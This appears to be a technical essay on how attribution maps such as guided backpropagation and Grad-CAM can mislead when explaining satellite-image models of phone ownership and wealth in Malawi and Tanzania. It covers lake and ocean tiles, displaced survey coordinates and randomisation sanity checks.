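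The same rule affects lakes. According to the specification, mirror-like reflections around noon are more likely to be marked as clouds. A filter could therefore reject pictures with sun glint on the water and keep those with dark water, making lakes look more alike in the training data than they really are.

Each image's metadata has separate entries related to darkness. One gives the sun's height above the horizon. Another labels the image "standard" or "test" quality, and a standard image needs a sun at least 10 degrees high. Users have to filter on these separately from cloud cover. The sample search in Planet's *Item Search*, for example, has one condition for standard quality and another for cloud cover. Leaving out the quality condition doesn't go against Planet's advice, since its *Image Quality* describes test images as appropriate for most uses.

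Oughton and Mathur used images from 2014 to 2016, which may have made this kind of mistake more likely. According to Planet's *Photometric Reconstruction through a Flock of Dove Cubesats*, the company released its first generations of satellites from the International Space Station, and satellites in that orbit pass over a place at different local times. Later ones pass over at about the same local time each day, crossing the equator between 9:30 and 11:30 in the morning. Planet now has a rule against taking pictures where the sun is lower than 10 degrees, according to its current documentation. If the same rule applied to the early satellites, something must have gone wrong for a night-time image to reach the archive.

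The image might also have been taken during the day. A camera fault or a processing error can produce a dark picture at midday, and Mathur describes the bad image in the other repository only as apparently faulty. The name of every Planet image includes the time of capture, which would show whether this one was taken at night.

### How a lake tile gets a village's label

A lake tile can get into the data without any mistake by the supplier. The sampling box covers 100 square kilometres, and the 20 locations can fall anywhere in it. If a village lies on a straight shore, about half of its box is water, and about ten of its tiles will show only water. Even when water covers a tenth of the box, the chance of drawing at least one water tile is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The privacy shift in the survey coordinates can also move a box further out over the lake.

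Each of these tiles has the same label as the tiles that show houses and roads. The network also receives only a random part of each tile during training, a standard way to add variety. If a tile has a village in one corner and a lake in another, that part will sometimes show only water but keep the village's label.

Suppose the training set contains 200 tiles of open water that look alike, and 100 of them come from villages in the highest bin of phone ownership, 50 from the next, 30 from the third and 20 from the lowest. Under the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the network minimises its error on these tiles by giving the four bins probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Water then counts as evidence of high phone ownership, and a good attribution method should highlight it. If the 200 tiles were spread evenly over the bins, the best output would be 0.25 for each, and water would not be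 evidence for any bin.

Malawi has a very long lake shore, so there could be many water tiles, but Oughton and Mathur didn't count them or report their labels. Counting them by label would be simple and would show whether water was useful for predicting the labels. It would also help explain the low accuracy on single tiles, since a network can do no better than predict the most common label for tiles that look the same.

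### What averaging does to a bad tile

A bad tile does much less harm to the estimate for a village than to its own classification. Let hₜ be the list of 4,096 numbers from tile t, w the regression's weights and b a constant. Then the estimate is

```
ŷ = b + w · (h₁ + h₂ + … + h₂₀)/20
  = [ (b + w · h₁) + (b + w · h₂) + … + (b + w · h₂₀) ] / 20
```

The second line shows that the estimate for the village is exactly the average of the estimates the 20 tiles would give separately. Averaging the five regressions doesn't change this, because an average of linear models is linear.

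Suppose that a night-time tile, used alone, would give an ownership estimate 0.4 higher than a daytime tile of the same spot, for instance 90% instead of 50%. The effect on the village depends on how many of its tiles have the fault:

```
 1 bad tile:     1 × 0.4 / 20  =  0.02
10 bad tiles:   10 × 0.4 / 20  =  0.20
20 bad tiles:   20 × 0.4 / 20  =  0.40
```

One bad tile moves the estimate by two percentage points, which hardly matters in a model with this much error. But if the fault shifts all 20 tiles the same way, averaging does not reduce the shift. The value of 0.4 is only an illustration, and the real shift could be larger, because a linear regression does not keep its estimates between 0 and 100%.

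A fault shared by all 20 tiles is quite possible for night-time images. According to Planet, images from the satellites in the space station's orbit cover about 20 by 12 km, so a single image can contain an entire sampling box. Oughton and Mathur took the most recent image available for each location. Locations a few kilometres apart will often have the same image or another from the same pass. They don't report whether the other 19 tiles in that cluster were also dark.

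A badly wrong estimate for one village would be nearly invisible in the published results. The Malawi test set has 234 clusters. If ownership varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a dark picture puts one previously correct estimate out by 0.4, the explained variance changes by

```
0.4² / (234 × 0.25²)  =  0.16 / 14.6  =  0.011
```

The score would fall from 0.412 to 0.401. It measures average performance, so rare faults barely affect it, and a good score on held-out villages can't rule out the unpredictable behaviour that the authors warn about.

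Water tiles are different, because the regression was fitted on villages that had them. If half of a lakeside village's tiles show water, its averaged numbers reflect that, and the regression can learn how much phone ownership is usual in lakeside villages. If the same pattern was common in training, it would be wrong to treat those ten tiles as ten errors. The pattern could still cause prediction errors in a new region where lakeside villages have a different level of ownership.

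To cover the whole country, *taddle*, the code repository for the study, divides the map into squares of 10 by 10 km and downloads 20 tiles for each. It leaves squares with fewer than 100 people grey because they are probably water, forest or desert. This removes the middle of a large lake but keeps the inhabited squares along the shore, including their water tiles. For Ethiopia, the repository recommends fewer tiles per square, because 20 would mean downloading 236,000 images. Using fewer tiles saves time but weakens the averaging. With five tiles per square, the single bad tile from the example would move the estimate by 0.08 instead of 0.02.

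### Which explanations remain open

The published evidence can't separate three of the four explanations for the lake. The mapping method may have drawn the shoreline regardless of what the network had learned. Tests of guided backpropagation on networks with random weights address this possibility directly. The network may also have relied on a chance correlation, since lake tiles inherit village labels and those labels could easily be uneven by chance. Or water may actually help to predict phone ownership. Population density alone explained 18% of the variance in Malawi, and the amount of water in a box limits how many people can live there, so lakes probably carry some information. The fourth explanation, that the tile was unlike the training data, is the weakest, because a network trained on Malawian villages has probably seen many tiles of water.

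Unfamiliarity is the most likely explanation for the highlights in the night-time tile, since almost all the other tiles show daylight. The mapping method could also have produced them by stretching weak gradients to full brightness. Coincidence is possible too. One night-time pass may have darkened several clusters that happened to share a label, or the tile may have been in the training set, in which case the network processed it about 30 times with the same label and may have memorised it.

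Measured night-time lights explained 20% of the variance in phone ownership in Malawi, slightly more than population density did. A night-time picture that showed a town's lights would therefore be informative to a person. But the night-time tile probably wasn't informative to this network, which had learned to use other features from daytime tiles, and a camera set for daylight may not record village lights.

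The next step would be to download a daytime image of the same spot and run both images through the network and the regression. The difference between the two estimates would replace the invented 0.4 in the calculation above. It would show how much the dark tile distorted the estimate, even if nobody could explain the tile's attribution map.

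## Does the lake light up because of the network or the mapping method?

Guided backpropagation, the method that Oughton and Mathur probably used, largely redraws the input image whatever the class, so the map of a tile with a lake in it will show the lake whether or not the network uses it. Applying the same method to an untrained network can show how much of a map comes from the method. If the lake still lights up, the highlight isn't evidence of anything the network learned about phones.

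### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into a randomisation test with two versions. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output towards the pixels, and drew a new map after each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest alone. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a seven might be labelled "two", and trained new networks on the result. These networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images, because they had learned nothing about how images and labels really go together.

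For the first version, they randomised Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. They also used a small convolutional network and a small fully connected one, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small pictures of clothing. The label test used only the small networks.

They compared the maps by eye and with four measures. Two were rank correlations, which measure how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels by importance. One kept the signs of the scores and the other ignored them. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The fourth compared the directions of edges. As a baseline for no similarity, they compared the gradient maps of 50 images with pure noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

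The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed when the weights were randomized or the labels shuffled. Guided backpropagation failed the weight test on every network, because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomized. Its maps did change after label shuffling, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a person could easily have accepted them as explanations.

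Guided Grad-CAM also failed. It multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, so all the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation. The coarse map only brightens or dims whole regions.

Grad-CAM's pass depends on the choice of measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed about as high as those of the two methods that failed, possibly because a smooth, blurry map has little fine structure for SSIM to compare.

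In the example closest to the satellite studies, Adebayo and colleagues used a network trained to predict a quantity rather than name an object. It estimated a child's age in months from an X-ray of the bones. They drew two guided backpropagation maps of the same X-ray, one with the trained network and one with completely random weights, and the maps were virtually indistinguishable.

### A shoreline worked by hand

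A network with three filters shows how this happens. Its input is the row of pixels from the earlier shoreline example, two of water and two of land, with values 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8. The filters are each two pixels wide, with weights (−1, 1), (−2, 1) and (−3, 1), and they slide along the row. At the shoreline they give 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. At the other positions they give zero or less, so the rectifier outputs zero.

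The score is the sum of the three shoreline responses, each multiplied by its last-layer weight. To get the plain gradient at a pixel, we multiply each filter's weight on that pixel by the filter's last-layer weight and add the three results. Guided backpropagation does the same but leaves out any filter whose last-layer weight is negative. The table compares three last layers. The four numbers in each map are for water, water, land and land, in that order.

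| Last-layer weights | Score | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, −4, 2, 0 |
| −1, 2, −3 | −1.0 | 0, 6, −2, 0 | 0, −4, 2, 0 |
| 2, 1, −1 | 1.5 | 0, −1, 2, 0 | 0, −4, 3, 0 |

With the first version of the last layer, the picture has no influence on the score, which stays at zero, so the plain gradient is blank. With the second, the shoreline counts against the class, and with the third it counts in favour. But once you remove the negative values and stretch each map to full brightness, the three guided maps are identical, with a white pixel on the land side of the shoreline and black everywhere else.

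The shoreline disappears from the guided map only if all three last-layer weights are negative. If their signs were random, that would happen one time in eight. With 64 such filters, it would practically never happen.

### Why the picture comes back

These filters make the arithmetic easy, but random filters have much the same effect. A filter gets past its rectifier only if it resembles the patch of image under it, in the sense that multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives a positive number. The surviving filters therefore all lean towards the patch. If you average many of them, their differences cancel and a copy of the patch remains:

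```
average of the surviving filters  ≈  constant × y / |y|
```

Here y is the patch, written as a vector of pixel values, and |y| is its length. Guided backpropagation computes this kind of average because it discards the negative signals from the layers above, which leaves only positive weights. In the plain gradient, positive and negative weights cancel, and a random network produces noise.

Nie and colleagues proved that in a random network with one layer of filters, the guided map approaches the input image as the number of filters grows, whichever class it is computed for. On the order of a thousand colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels are enough to bring the error below 0.1. Small filters help because a short list of pixel values is easier to recover than a long one. In their experiments, the guided map reproduced a photograph of a cat better with a convolutional network of 64 filters than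 with a fully connected network of 70,000 hidden units.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extended the result to several related methods. They also showed that the random weights needn't follow a bell curve, as long as they favour no particular direction.

Trained filters do favour particular directions, so a trained network redraws only part of the image. Nie and colleagues expect patches without edges to drop out in the first layer, which mostly detects edges. Later layers remove more. Because some of the background is missing, the result can look more selective than the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

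This selection has little to do with the class. Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes across 10,000 ImageNet images, and the guided maps differed far less than the plain gradients. They also made a barely noticeable change to a photograph of a panda that led the network to classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient changed a lot, but the guided map hardly changed.

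They then used VGG-16 to find out which layers shape the map. With trained convolutional layers and random fully connected layers, the guided map was almost the same as for the fully trained network. Randomising only the first convolutional layer made it blurry. So training does affect the guided map, but mainly by determining which patches the convolutional layers pass on. The fully connected layers, which weigh those patches for or against a class, have little effect on it.

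Oughton and Mathur's network has three fully connected layers, which determine whether a feature counts towards high or low phone ownership. If the network behaves like VGG-16, a guided map of a Malawian tile would look much the same for all four ownership bins.

### Shorelines, ripples and smooth water

If the method mostly redraws edges, lake shores, ripples, boat wakes and patches of sun glint should all be bright. Roads should be bright too, because they are long strips that contrast with what is on either side. The road highlights in the phone-ownership maps are more reassuring than the others because a person would expect the network to use roads, but they are weaker evidence of this if an edge detector would also highlight them. The maps in Mathur's related poverty project tend to highlight roads and the edges of bodies of water, as expected if the method redraws edges.

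A bright, smooth interior is harder to explain this way. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a network that sums the rectified outputs of a single 3-by-3 filter. The gradient at each pixel depends only on where the filter is active in the surrounding 3-by-3 block. That pattern is the same across a uniform surface, so every pixel there gets the same value, while pixels near an edge get different ones. The uniform value can be anything, but it is zero for a filter that only detects edges, because that filter's positive and negative weights cancel. In the hand-worked example, the water pixel away from the shore is zero in every map.

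A filter that responds to the dark surface itself doesn't make the interior bright either. The earlier example, with weights of −1 and −1 and a bias of 1, is active over open water, but its negative weights cause guided backpropagation to give the water negative values. Oughton and Mathur removed negative values before plotting, which would turn the water black even if the network relied on it heavily. In a map made this way, smooth water can be bright only through filters that respond more strongly when the water gets brighter in some band, such as blue.

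A mapping method that redraws the input image could in principle reproduce a lake's blue colour. But when Zheng, Sang and Xu examined a trained VGG-16, they found that its lowest layers had lost most of the colour and kept edges and textures. An evenly bright lake would therefore be better evidence of a learned filter for water than a bright rim would. This reasoning fails if the software plots absolute values, because water with strongly negative values would also look bright.

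A test on an ordinary photograph of a lake makes it somewhat less likely that a smooth lake lights up in any network regardless of training. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) kept the lower layers of VGG-16 and randomised everything above them, five times. They drew the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. The lake surface had little relevance in either the trained network or the randomised ones, because the lower layers barely responded to uniform surfaces. However, this was only one photograph, and the mapping method was different.

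Uniform patches do stand out in some vision transformers, for a different reason. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) found that these networks can develop unusually large internal values at a few patches, mostly in uniform background. According to the summary in *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025), the values there hold less information about the patch and more about the whole image, as if the network were using spare patches for storage. The original remedy is to retrain the network with a few extra inputs, called registers, that can store this information instead. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four as standard, while *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) gets a similar effect without retraining by editing the neurons that create the large values. Smooth water would be an obvious place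 for such storage, so a map of internal values could highlight a lake even if its contents didn't matter. There seems to be no published evidence of this in satellite models, and it wouldn't explain the lake in the phone-ownership example, because that network is convolutional.

### Stretching each map to full brightness

The night-time tile needs a different explanation from the lake, because its highlights were widespread. One candidate is the rescaling described earlier, which stretches each map to its own range:

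```
displayed value = (raw value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)
```

Suppose the raw scores run from 0 to 0.8 on a tile of a village and from 0 to 0.002 on a dark tile.

| | Village tile | Dark tile |
|---|---|---|
| Highest raw score | 0.8 | 0.002 |
| Raw score of a mid-grey pixel | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Brightest pixel, each map stretched separately | 1 | 1 |
| Brightest pixel, both maps on the village scale | 1 | 0.0025 |

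The two maps look equally bright when stretched separately, although their scores differ by a factor of 400. On a shared scale, the whole dark tile would appear black, because 0.0025 is less than one step on a screen with 256 shades of grey.

In *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier version of the randomisation study, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) pointed out that this stretching destroys information about magnitude. They used the example of integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the real one and multiplies it by the difference between the two. Its scores add up to the change in the network's output between the two images. As they randomised a digit-recognition network, this sum fell towards zero, but every map still filled the full range from black to white. So a random network's map can look as strong as a trained network's even when its scores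 are tiny.

If a map keeps its negative scores, stretching also brightens pixels that have no effect. With raw scores from −0.4 to 0.8, a score of zero becomes 0.33 on the displayed map. An entire lake with zero gradient would then appear grey, which someone could mistake for a weak highlight.

Stretching is only a possible cause of widespread highlights like those on the night-time tile, because the scores on a dark tile might not be small. In a rectifier network without biases, multiplying every pixel by 0.01 leaves every rectifier in the same state, so the gradient doesn't change. Faint camera noise in a dark picture could then appear as strongly on the map as roofs in a bright one. Real networks have biases, and preprocessing often subtracts an average colour first, so this is only approximately true for them. Printing the highest raw score beside each map would show whether the scores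 were large or software had stretched weak ones.

### Does failing the test disqualify a method?

Sundararajan and Taly also objected to how the maps were compared. Some of the original results ignored the signs of the scores, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives each black pixel a score of zero in any network, which raises the rank correlation. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation between the trained and random maps fell to zero. This is a good defence of integrated gradients, but it doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, which redraws the image for a different reason.

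Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images determines the result of such checks. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should use the digit and a random network will respond to it too. The two maps can therefore be alike even if the mapping method works correctly.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a correct map would look visibly different from one that highlights everything in the picture. In one task, each image paired an object from one group of ImageNet classes, such as an espresso, with an object from another group, such as a baboon, and only the first determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network and for a network trained on ordinary ImageNet images. After the trained network was trained further on the pairs, the map highlighted only the espresso.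 They concluded that guided backpropagation passes the test on such tasks, though they based this on example maps.

This is probably consistent with Nie and colleagues' result, though it seems to contradict it. To do well on the pairs, the network had to ignore the baboon, and training could have changed the convolutional layers, which shape a guided map, so that they no longer passed the baboon on. In the phone-ownership study, a lake missing from the guided map would then be fairly good evidence that the network discards lakes, but a lake that remains would be weaker evidence that the network uses them. That network put most held-out tiles in the wrong bin, so its training may never have removed features that were merely useless.

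A satellite tile also contains many things that might or might not matter, so it is closer to an image of an espresso beside a baboon than to one of a single digit. The randomisation test should therefore be more informative on satellite tiles than it was on MNIST.

Binder and colleagues raised two further problems. The first is that noise gets the best scores. SSIM depends on how two maps vary together, and independent noise doesn't vary together with anything. A method that produced fresh noise each time without using the network would pass almost perfectly. Plain gradients are noisy, so some of their success in the test may come from the noise.

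The second problem is that randomising the upper layers doesn't erase everything below them. Regions with large activations tend to stay influential whatever random weights come next. Binder and colleagues proved that if two groups of units are the same size and one has activations at least ten times as large as the other, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive response in the next layer. An accurate map should therefore still partly resemble the original after randomisation.

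Zheng, Sang and Xu disagree that large activations explain the maps from guided backpropagation. They drew maps from only the smallest tenth of the active units in a high layer and got nearly the same picture as from the largest tenth. The original test had replaced the weights in the upper layers with random ones. When they deleted most of those weights instead, the guided maps lost much of their content. So guided backpropagation is sensitive to some changes in the upper layers, but not to random weights, because these still allow the averaging that brings the image back.

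Guided backpropagation also did well in a test that compares maps with the network's output. Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, and measured how far the prediction fell. Across 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, it fell further when they blurred the regions chosen by guided backpropagation than when they blurred those chosen by the plain gradient or integrated gradients. This is evidence that the method finds pixels that matter to the network. But edges are important for recognising objects, and blurring destroys them, so a simple edge detector, which the comparison didn't include, might have done well too. The test also can't check a highlight on calm water, because a blurred patch of smooth lake looks almost the same as the original.

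Binder and colleagues accept randomisation as a yes-or-no check on whether a map responds to the weights, but they object to using the scores to rank methods that pass. Guided backpropagation had trouble with the yes-or-no check in the original experiments, so their objection to ranking doesn't apply to that result.

### What a pass proves

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls both versions of the test necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies the weight test to a new method, but only as a complementary check, citing criticisms by Binder and colleagues.

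*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to all kinds of explanation. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity with the standard analysis of the time. For any finding about a trained network, the paper recommends repeating the analysis on randomised networks and reporting how often they produce an equally strong result. It also describes passing this test as a low bar. Several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, and all of them might pass.

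This comparison would take little work for a lake tile. Someone could outline the lake by hand, split it into a strip along the shore and a smooth interior, and measure the share of the guided map's total brightness in each. Suppose the interior has 30% of the brightness with the trained network and between 5% and 20% with each of 20 random ones. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, its interior share would be the highest only one time in 21, or a little under 5% of the time. Display scaling wouldn't affect the result, because each share is a fraction of the map's own total.

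Completely random weights are only one possible comparison, and others separate the explanations better.

| Network used for comparison | What follows if the lake is just as bright |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The method can draw the lake from the image alone |
| ImageNet weights, before any phone training | The highlight doesn't require phone data |
| Same training, with labels shuffled between villages | The highlight doesn't require a true link between tiles and phones |
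| Trained filters, random fully connected layers | The highlight doesn't require the layers that weigh features for each bin |

The shuffle has to reassign labels by village, so that the 20 tiles of a village still share one label. Otherwise the new network would have a harder memorization task than the original, and its map could differ for that reason alone.

If the lake's interior lights up only after training on the real labels, the mapping method is unlikely to be the cause. The network has probably learned to respond to water, either because of a coincidence in the survey or because water is really connected with phone ownership, and the randomisation test can't distinguish between the two. If the lake is equally bright in every row of the table, the guided map is no evidence of how much, if at all, the network depends on the water. To find out, someone would have to replace the water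 in the tile with something else and measure how much the estimate changes.

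## An ocean tile labelled with a village's wealth

Sarmadi and colleagues doubted that the filter pictures in earlier studies revealed much about wealth, because ImageNet training alone might produce the same filters. They therefore built a wealth model for Tanzania and tried several ways of explaining it. They altered every image in a dataset to see how the predictions changed. The image for one of the 608 survey sites shows only sea, but it is labelled with the wealth of a real village. Grad-CAM highlights several regions of the water.

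### The wealth model

The labels came from the 2015–16 round of the Demographic and Health Surveys, a programme of household surveys in more than 90 countries. Interviewers in Tanzania visited 12,563 households in 608 clusters, about 21 in each, and recorded each household's type of flooring, source of drinking water, and possessions such as televisions and bicycles. The programme combines these answers into a wealth index.

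The Sentinel-2 images have 10-metre pixels and each cover about 2 by 2 km. Sarmadi and colleagues followed the night-light method of Jean and colleagues, but used the compact MobileNetV2, which turns each image into 1,280 numbers for the ridge regression. The reported R² ranges from 0.57 to 0.67, meaning the model explains more than half of the variation in wealth between sites.

In a follow-up study, *Human bias and CNNs’ superior insights in satellite based poverty mapping*, Sarmadi, Wahab and colleagues (2024) used a slightly updated set of images and predicted five wealth classes instead of the index. They report an R² of 0.81 for night-time light at the same sites. They also describe a version of the model that takes in a 3 by 3 block of images, about 6 km across. The wider view helps because the village is often not in the central image.

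### How a village's label reaches the sea

Like the publishers of the Uganda survey, the programme shifts each cluster's location before release to protect privacy. *Geographic Displacement Procedure and Georeferenced Data Release Policy* (Burgert, Colston and colleagues, 2013) describes the method. Field teams usually record the centre of the populated area with a GPS receiver accurate to 15 metres or better. Software then moves the point in a random direction by a random distance, up to 2 km for an urban cluster and 5 km for a rural one. For one rural cluster in a hundred, the limit is 10 km. Every distance up to the limit is equally likely, so the average shift is about 1 km for urban clusters and 2.5 km for rural ones.

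If the new point falls outside the country or the survey region, the software draws again. In surveys released since 2009, the point must also stay within the same second-level administrative unit where possible, according to The DHS Program's *GPS Data Collection*. None of the published steps checks for water, so a Tanzanian point can end up at sea if the boundary file extends past the shoreline. These files vary in precision along coasts. The US Forest Service has a rule against moving its forest plots into large bodies of water, as Burgert and colleagues mention.

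Researchers then download the image at the published point and pair it with the village's answers. The answers and the image are both accurate, but they may come from places several kilometres apart. In the phone-ownership study, lake tiles could also come from randomly sampling locations inside a large box. Here, the random shift alone can fill the central image with water.

A simple case shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a rural village lies d km inland from a straight shore, and the image is 2 km wide with two sides parallel to the shore. The image shows only sea if the shift moves its centre more than t = d + 1 km towards the water. For a shift of length r, a fraction arccos(t/r)/π of all directions will do that. Averaging over every length from 0 to the limit R gives

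```
P = (1/π) · [ arccos(t/R) − (t/R) · arcosh(R/t) ]
```

| Distance of village from shore | Chance of an all-sea image (R = 5 km) |
|---|---|
| 0 km | 29% |
| 1 km | 17% |
| 2 km | 9% |
| 3 km | 3% |
| 4 km or more | 0% |

The boundary check would lower these figures, perhaps to zero where the boundary file follows the shore closely. Without the check, a survey with several dozen coastal villages would probably produce more than one image that shows only sea.

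Images that show land but miss the village are much more common. The next table gives the chance that the centre of the village lies inside the image. The calculation ignores the boundary check and the few rural points that can be moved up to 10 km.

| Width of image | Urban cluster | Rural cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 56% | 22% |
| 6 km | 100% | 67% |

So more than three quarters of the 2 km images for rural sites would miss the centre of the village whose wealth they are meant to predict. The model still explains more than half of the variation in wealth, which suggests the surrounding landscape contains a lot of information about it. Some of the model's accuracy probably comes from distinguishing towns from countryside, which it can do even when the image is a few kilometres off.

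An all-sea image contains no houses, but it does show that the village is near the coast, which could help to predict its wealth. More generally, Hall, Ohlsson and Rögnvaldsson (2022) note in *A review of explainable AI in the satellite data, deep machine learning* that much persistent poverty depends on geography, so a model may pick up associations between types of landscape and poverty.

### Did the wrong label cause the highlights?

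The sea tile's wrong label probably had little effect on the model. The convolutional layers learned from night-time lights, which satellites measure at the place shown in the image. If a sea tile appeared at that stage, its label was the brightness of the sea. The village's wealth was used only in the ridge regression, where the sea image was one of 608 examples and could have shifted the weights only a little. In the phone-ownership study, by contrast, the whole network trained on labels from the villages.

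Displacement could still do more harm if it affected many coastal sites. As with the lakeside villages in the phone-ownership study, the regression could then learn to associate water with the label in a way that fails on another coast.

### What Grad-CAM adds up

Sarmadi and colleagues tried four mapping methods, including Grad-CAM. The maps differed from method to method, and they concluded that none explained the output convincingly. They also found that the sum of the values in a Grad-CAM map had a correlation of 0.99 with the model's output. They say this correlation should be expected, so it is weaker evidence for Grad-CAM than it may seem.

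The reason is in the last steps of the model. MobileNetV2 normally ends by averaging each of its 1,280 final activation maps, which gives one number per map. Let Aₖ be activation map k, with Z cells, and let wₖ be its weight in the ridge regression. If the model uses this standard averaging, its output is

```
y = b + Σk wₖ · (1/Z) Σij Aₖ(i,j)
```

Increasing any one cell of Aₖ by a small amount changes the output by wₖ/Z times that amount, so the gradient is the same in every cell. Its average, the Grad-CAM weight αₖ, is also wₖ/Z. Without the rectifier, the map and its sum are then

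```
L(i,j)       =  Σk αₖ Aₖ(i,j)  =  (1/Z) Σk wₖ Aₖ(i,j)
Σij L(i,j)   =  Σk wₖ · (1/Z) Σij Aₖ(i,j)  =  y − b
```

The sum of the unrectified map is therefore the output minus a constant, so the sum and the output have a correlation of exactly 1. If the regression first standardises the 1,280 numbers, the weights and the constant change but the correlation doesn't. The usual rectifier removes the negative cells, which could explain why the reported figure is 0.99 instead of 1. A high correlation confirms that the software computes the map correctly, but it would be just as high for a model that had learned only coincidences.

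It also says very little about location. Take two maps with four cells each, for an image with houses in the upper left and water in the lower right:

```
map A:  [0.6 0.1; 0.1 0.0]     sum = 0.8
map B:  [0.0 0.1; 0.1 0.6]     sum = 0.8
```

Map A highlights the houses and map B highlights the water, but both have the same sum. Randomly shuffling the cells within each of the 608 maps would not change the correlation between their sums and the output.

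### What a bright patch of sea means

The derivation rules out one possible fault in the ocean map. In an earlier example, Grad-CAM highlighted a corner that the network didn't use, because it averaged gradients that differed from cell to cell. In this model the gradients are the same in every cell, so averaging them loses nothing, and a highlighted cell over the sea does add to the predicted wealth.

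A positive cell raises the prediction only relative to a cell where no filter responds, and no real image looks like that. Suppose the constant b is −1 and the map for an average site sums to 1, so its predicted wealth is 0. If the map for the ocean site sums to 0.4, its predicted wealth is −0.6. The model would then rate the ocean site as poorer than average even if every cell of its map were positive. To find out whether the model treats the sea as a sign of wealth, you would have to compare the ocean cells with those of a typical site.

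Rescaling could also produce the separate patches. A 224-pixel image, the standard size for MobileNetV2, gives a final grid of 7 by 7 cells. If the ocean map sums to 0.4, its 49 cells average about 0.008. Waves, glint or the padding at the border might make the cells vary only from 0.0080 to 0.0084. Stretching the map to full brightness would turn those differences into clear highlights.

The grid also limits the detail in any Grad-CAM map of this model. Each cell is 320 metres across and draws on a wider area, so the map can't pick out a single house or boat. A method that scores individual pixels divides the area of one cell into 1,024 parts. The two maps would look quite different even if both were accurate, so disagreement between methods doesn't by itself show that one is wrong.

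### Altering every image

The other tests don't rely on maps. Sarmadi and colleagues changed the images and measured what happened to the predictions across the whole set.

One test cuts the images into squares and shuffles them. This keeps everything inside a square but breaks up anything larger, such as a long road or the layout of a village. If accuracy holds with large squares but falls with smaller ones, the model relies on structures about as big as the squares at which accuracy starts to fall. The model's design makes it partly resistant to shuffling, because averaging the activation maps discards the location of each response. When the squares are much larger than the image area each map cell draws on, only the artificial edges between squares should change the output much. Shuffling also leaves the amount of water the same, so it can't show whether the model uses water.

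They also filtered the images by the size of the detail, and found that details 20 to 30 metres across matter most. With 10-metre pixels, these details are two or three pixels across, about the finest the images can show. Hall and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an object must cover at least four pixels to be observable, which here means a square of 20 by 20 metres. Details of this size could plausibly be small groups of buildings, tracks or the edges of fields.

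Hall and colleagues cite another group that got equally good predictions from low-resolution images and so suggested that small details may not matter. The two findings are compatible if "small" refers to different sizes. A 25-metre detail is small in a Sentinel-2 image but large in a commercial image with pixels under a metre wide.

Calm sea has little detail at this scale, so the filtering test makes it less likely that water contributes much of the model's accuracy. The test doesn't rule this out, because a model that treats fine detail as a sign of buildings can also treat smooth areas as a sign that there are none.

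For the third test, Sarmadi and colleagues sorted the pixels into groups by colour and turned one group at a time grey. This comes closest to testing whether the model needs the sea, since one of the groups may include water. But water shares its colour with other dark surfaces, such as shadows and dense forest, so a loss of accuracy could come from any of them. Grey also has the usual problem of a baseline value, because a lake painted grey is still a shape unlike those in the network's training images. With a map of water bodies, someone could run a cleaner test by greying out only the water, then only an equal area of land, and comparing the losses in accuracy.

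Even with these limits, the tests measure accuracy against the survey data at all 608 sites, which the attribution maps can't do. Nobody has to choose a striking example or judge by eye whether a highlight makes sense. But because the score is an average, a strange prediction for the one site at sea would barely change it.

### Can people tell what is informative?

To call a highlight meaningless, a viewer needs some idea of what wealth looks like from above. Sarmadi and colleagues tested how well experts can judge wealth this way by asking 102 of them to rate images of the same 608 sites. According to the follow-up study, half of the experts had a doctorate, and half had more than ten years of fieldwork in sub-Saharan Africa. They sorted each site into one of five wealth classes, using images with pixels about 0.6 metres wide.

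In the follow-up, the researchers also tried a middle way. They scored each image on features such as building density and roofing material, which they had chosen from the literature and discussions with experts, and trained two simple classifiers on the scores. The table shows how often each method chose the right class, how often it came within one class, and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing.

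| Method | Right class | Within one class | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression on scored features | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Random forest on scored features | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| Network | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Random guesses | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

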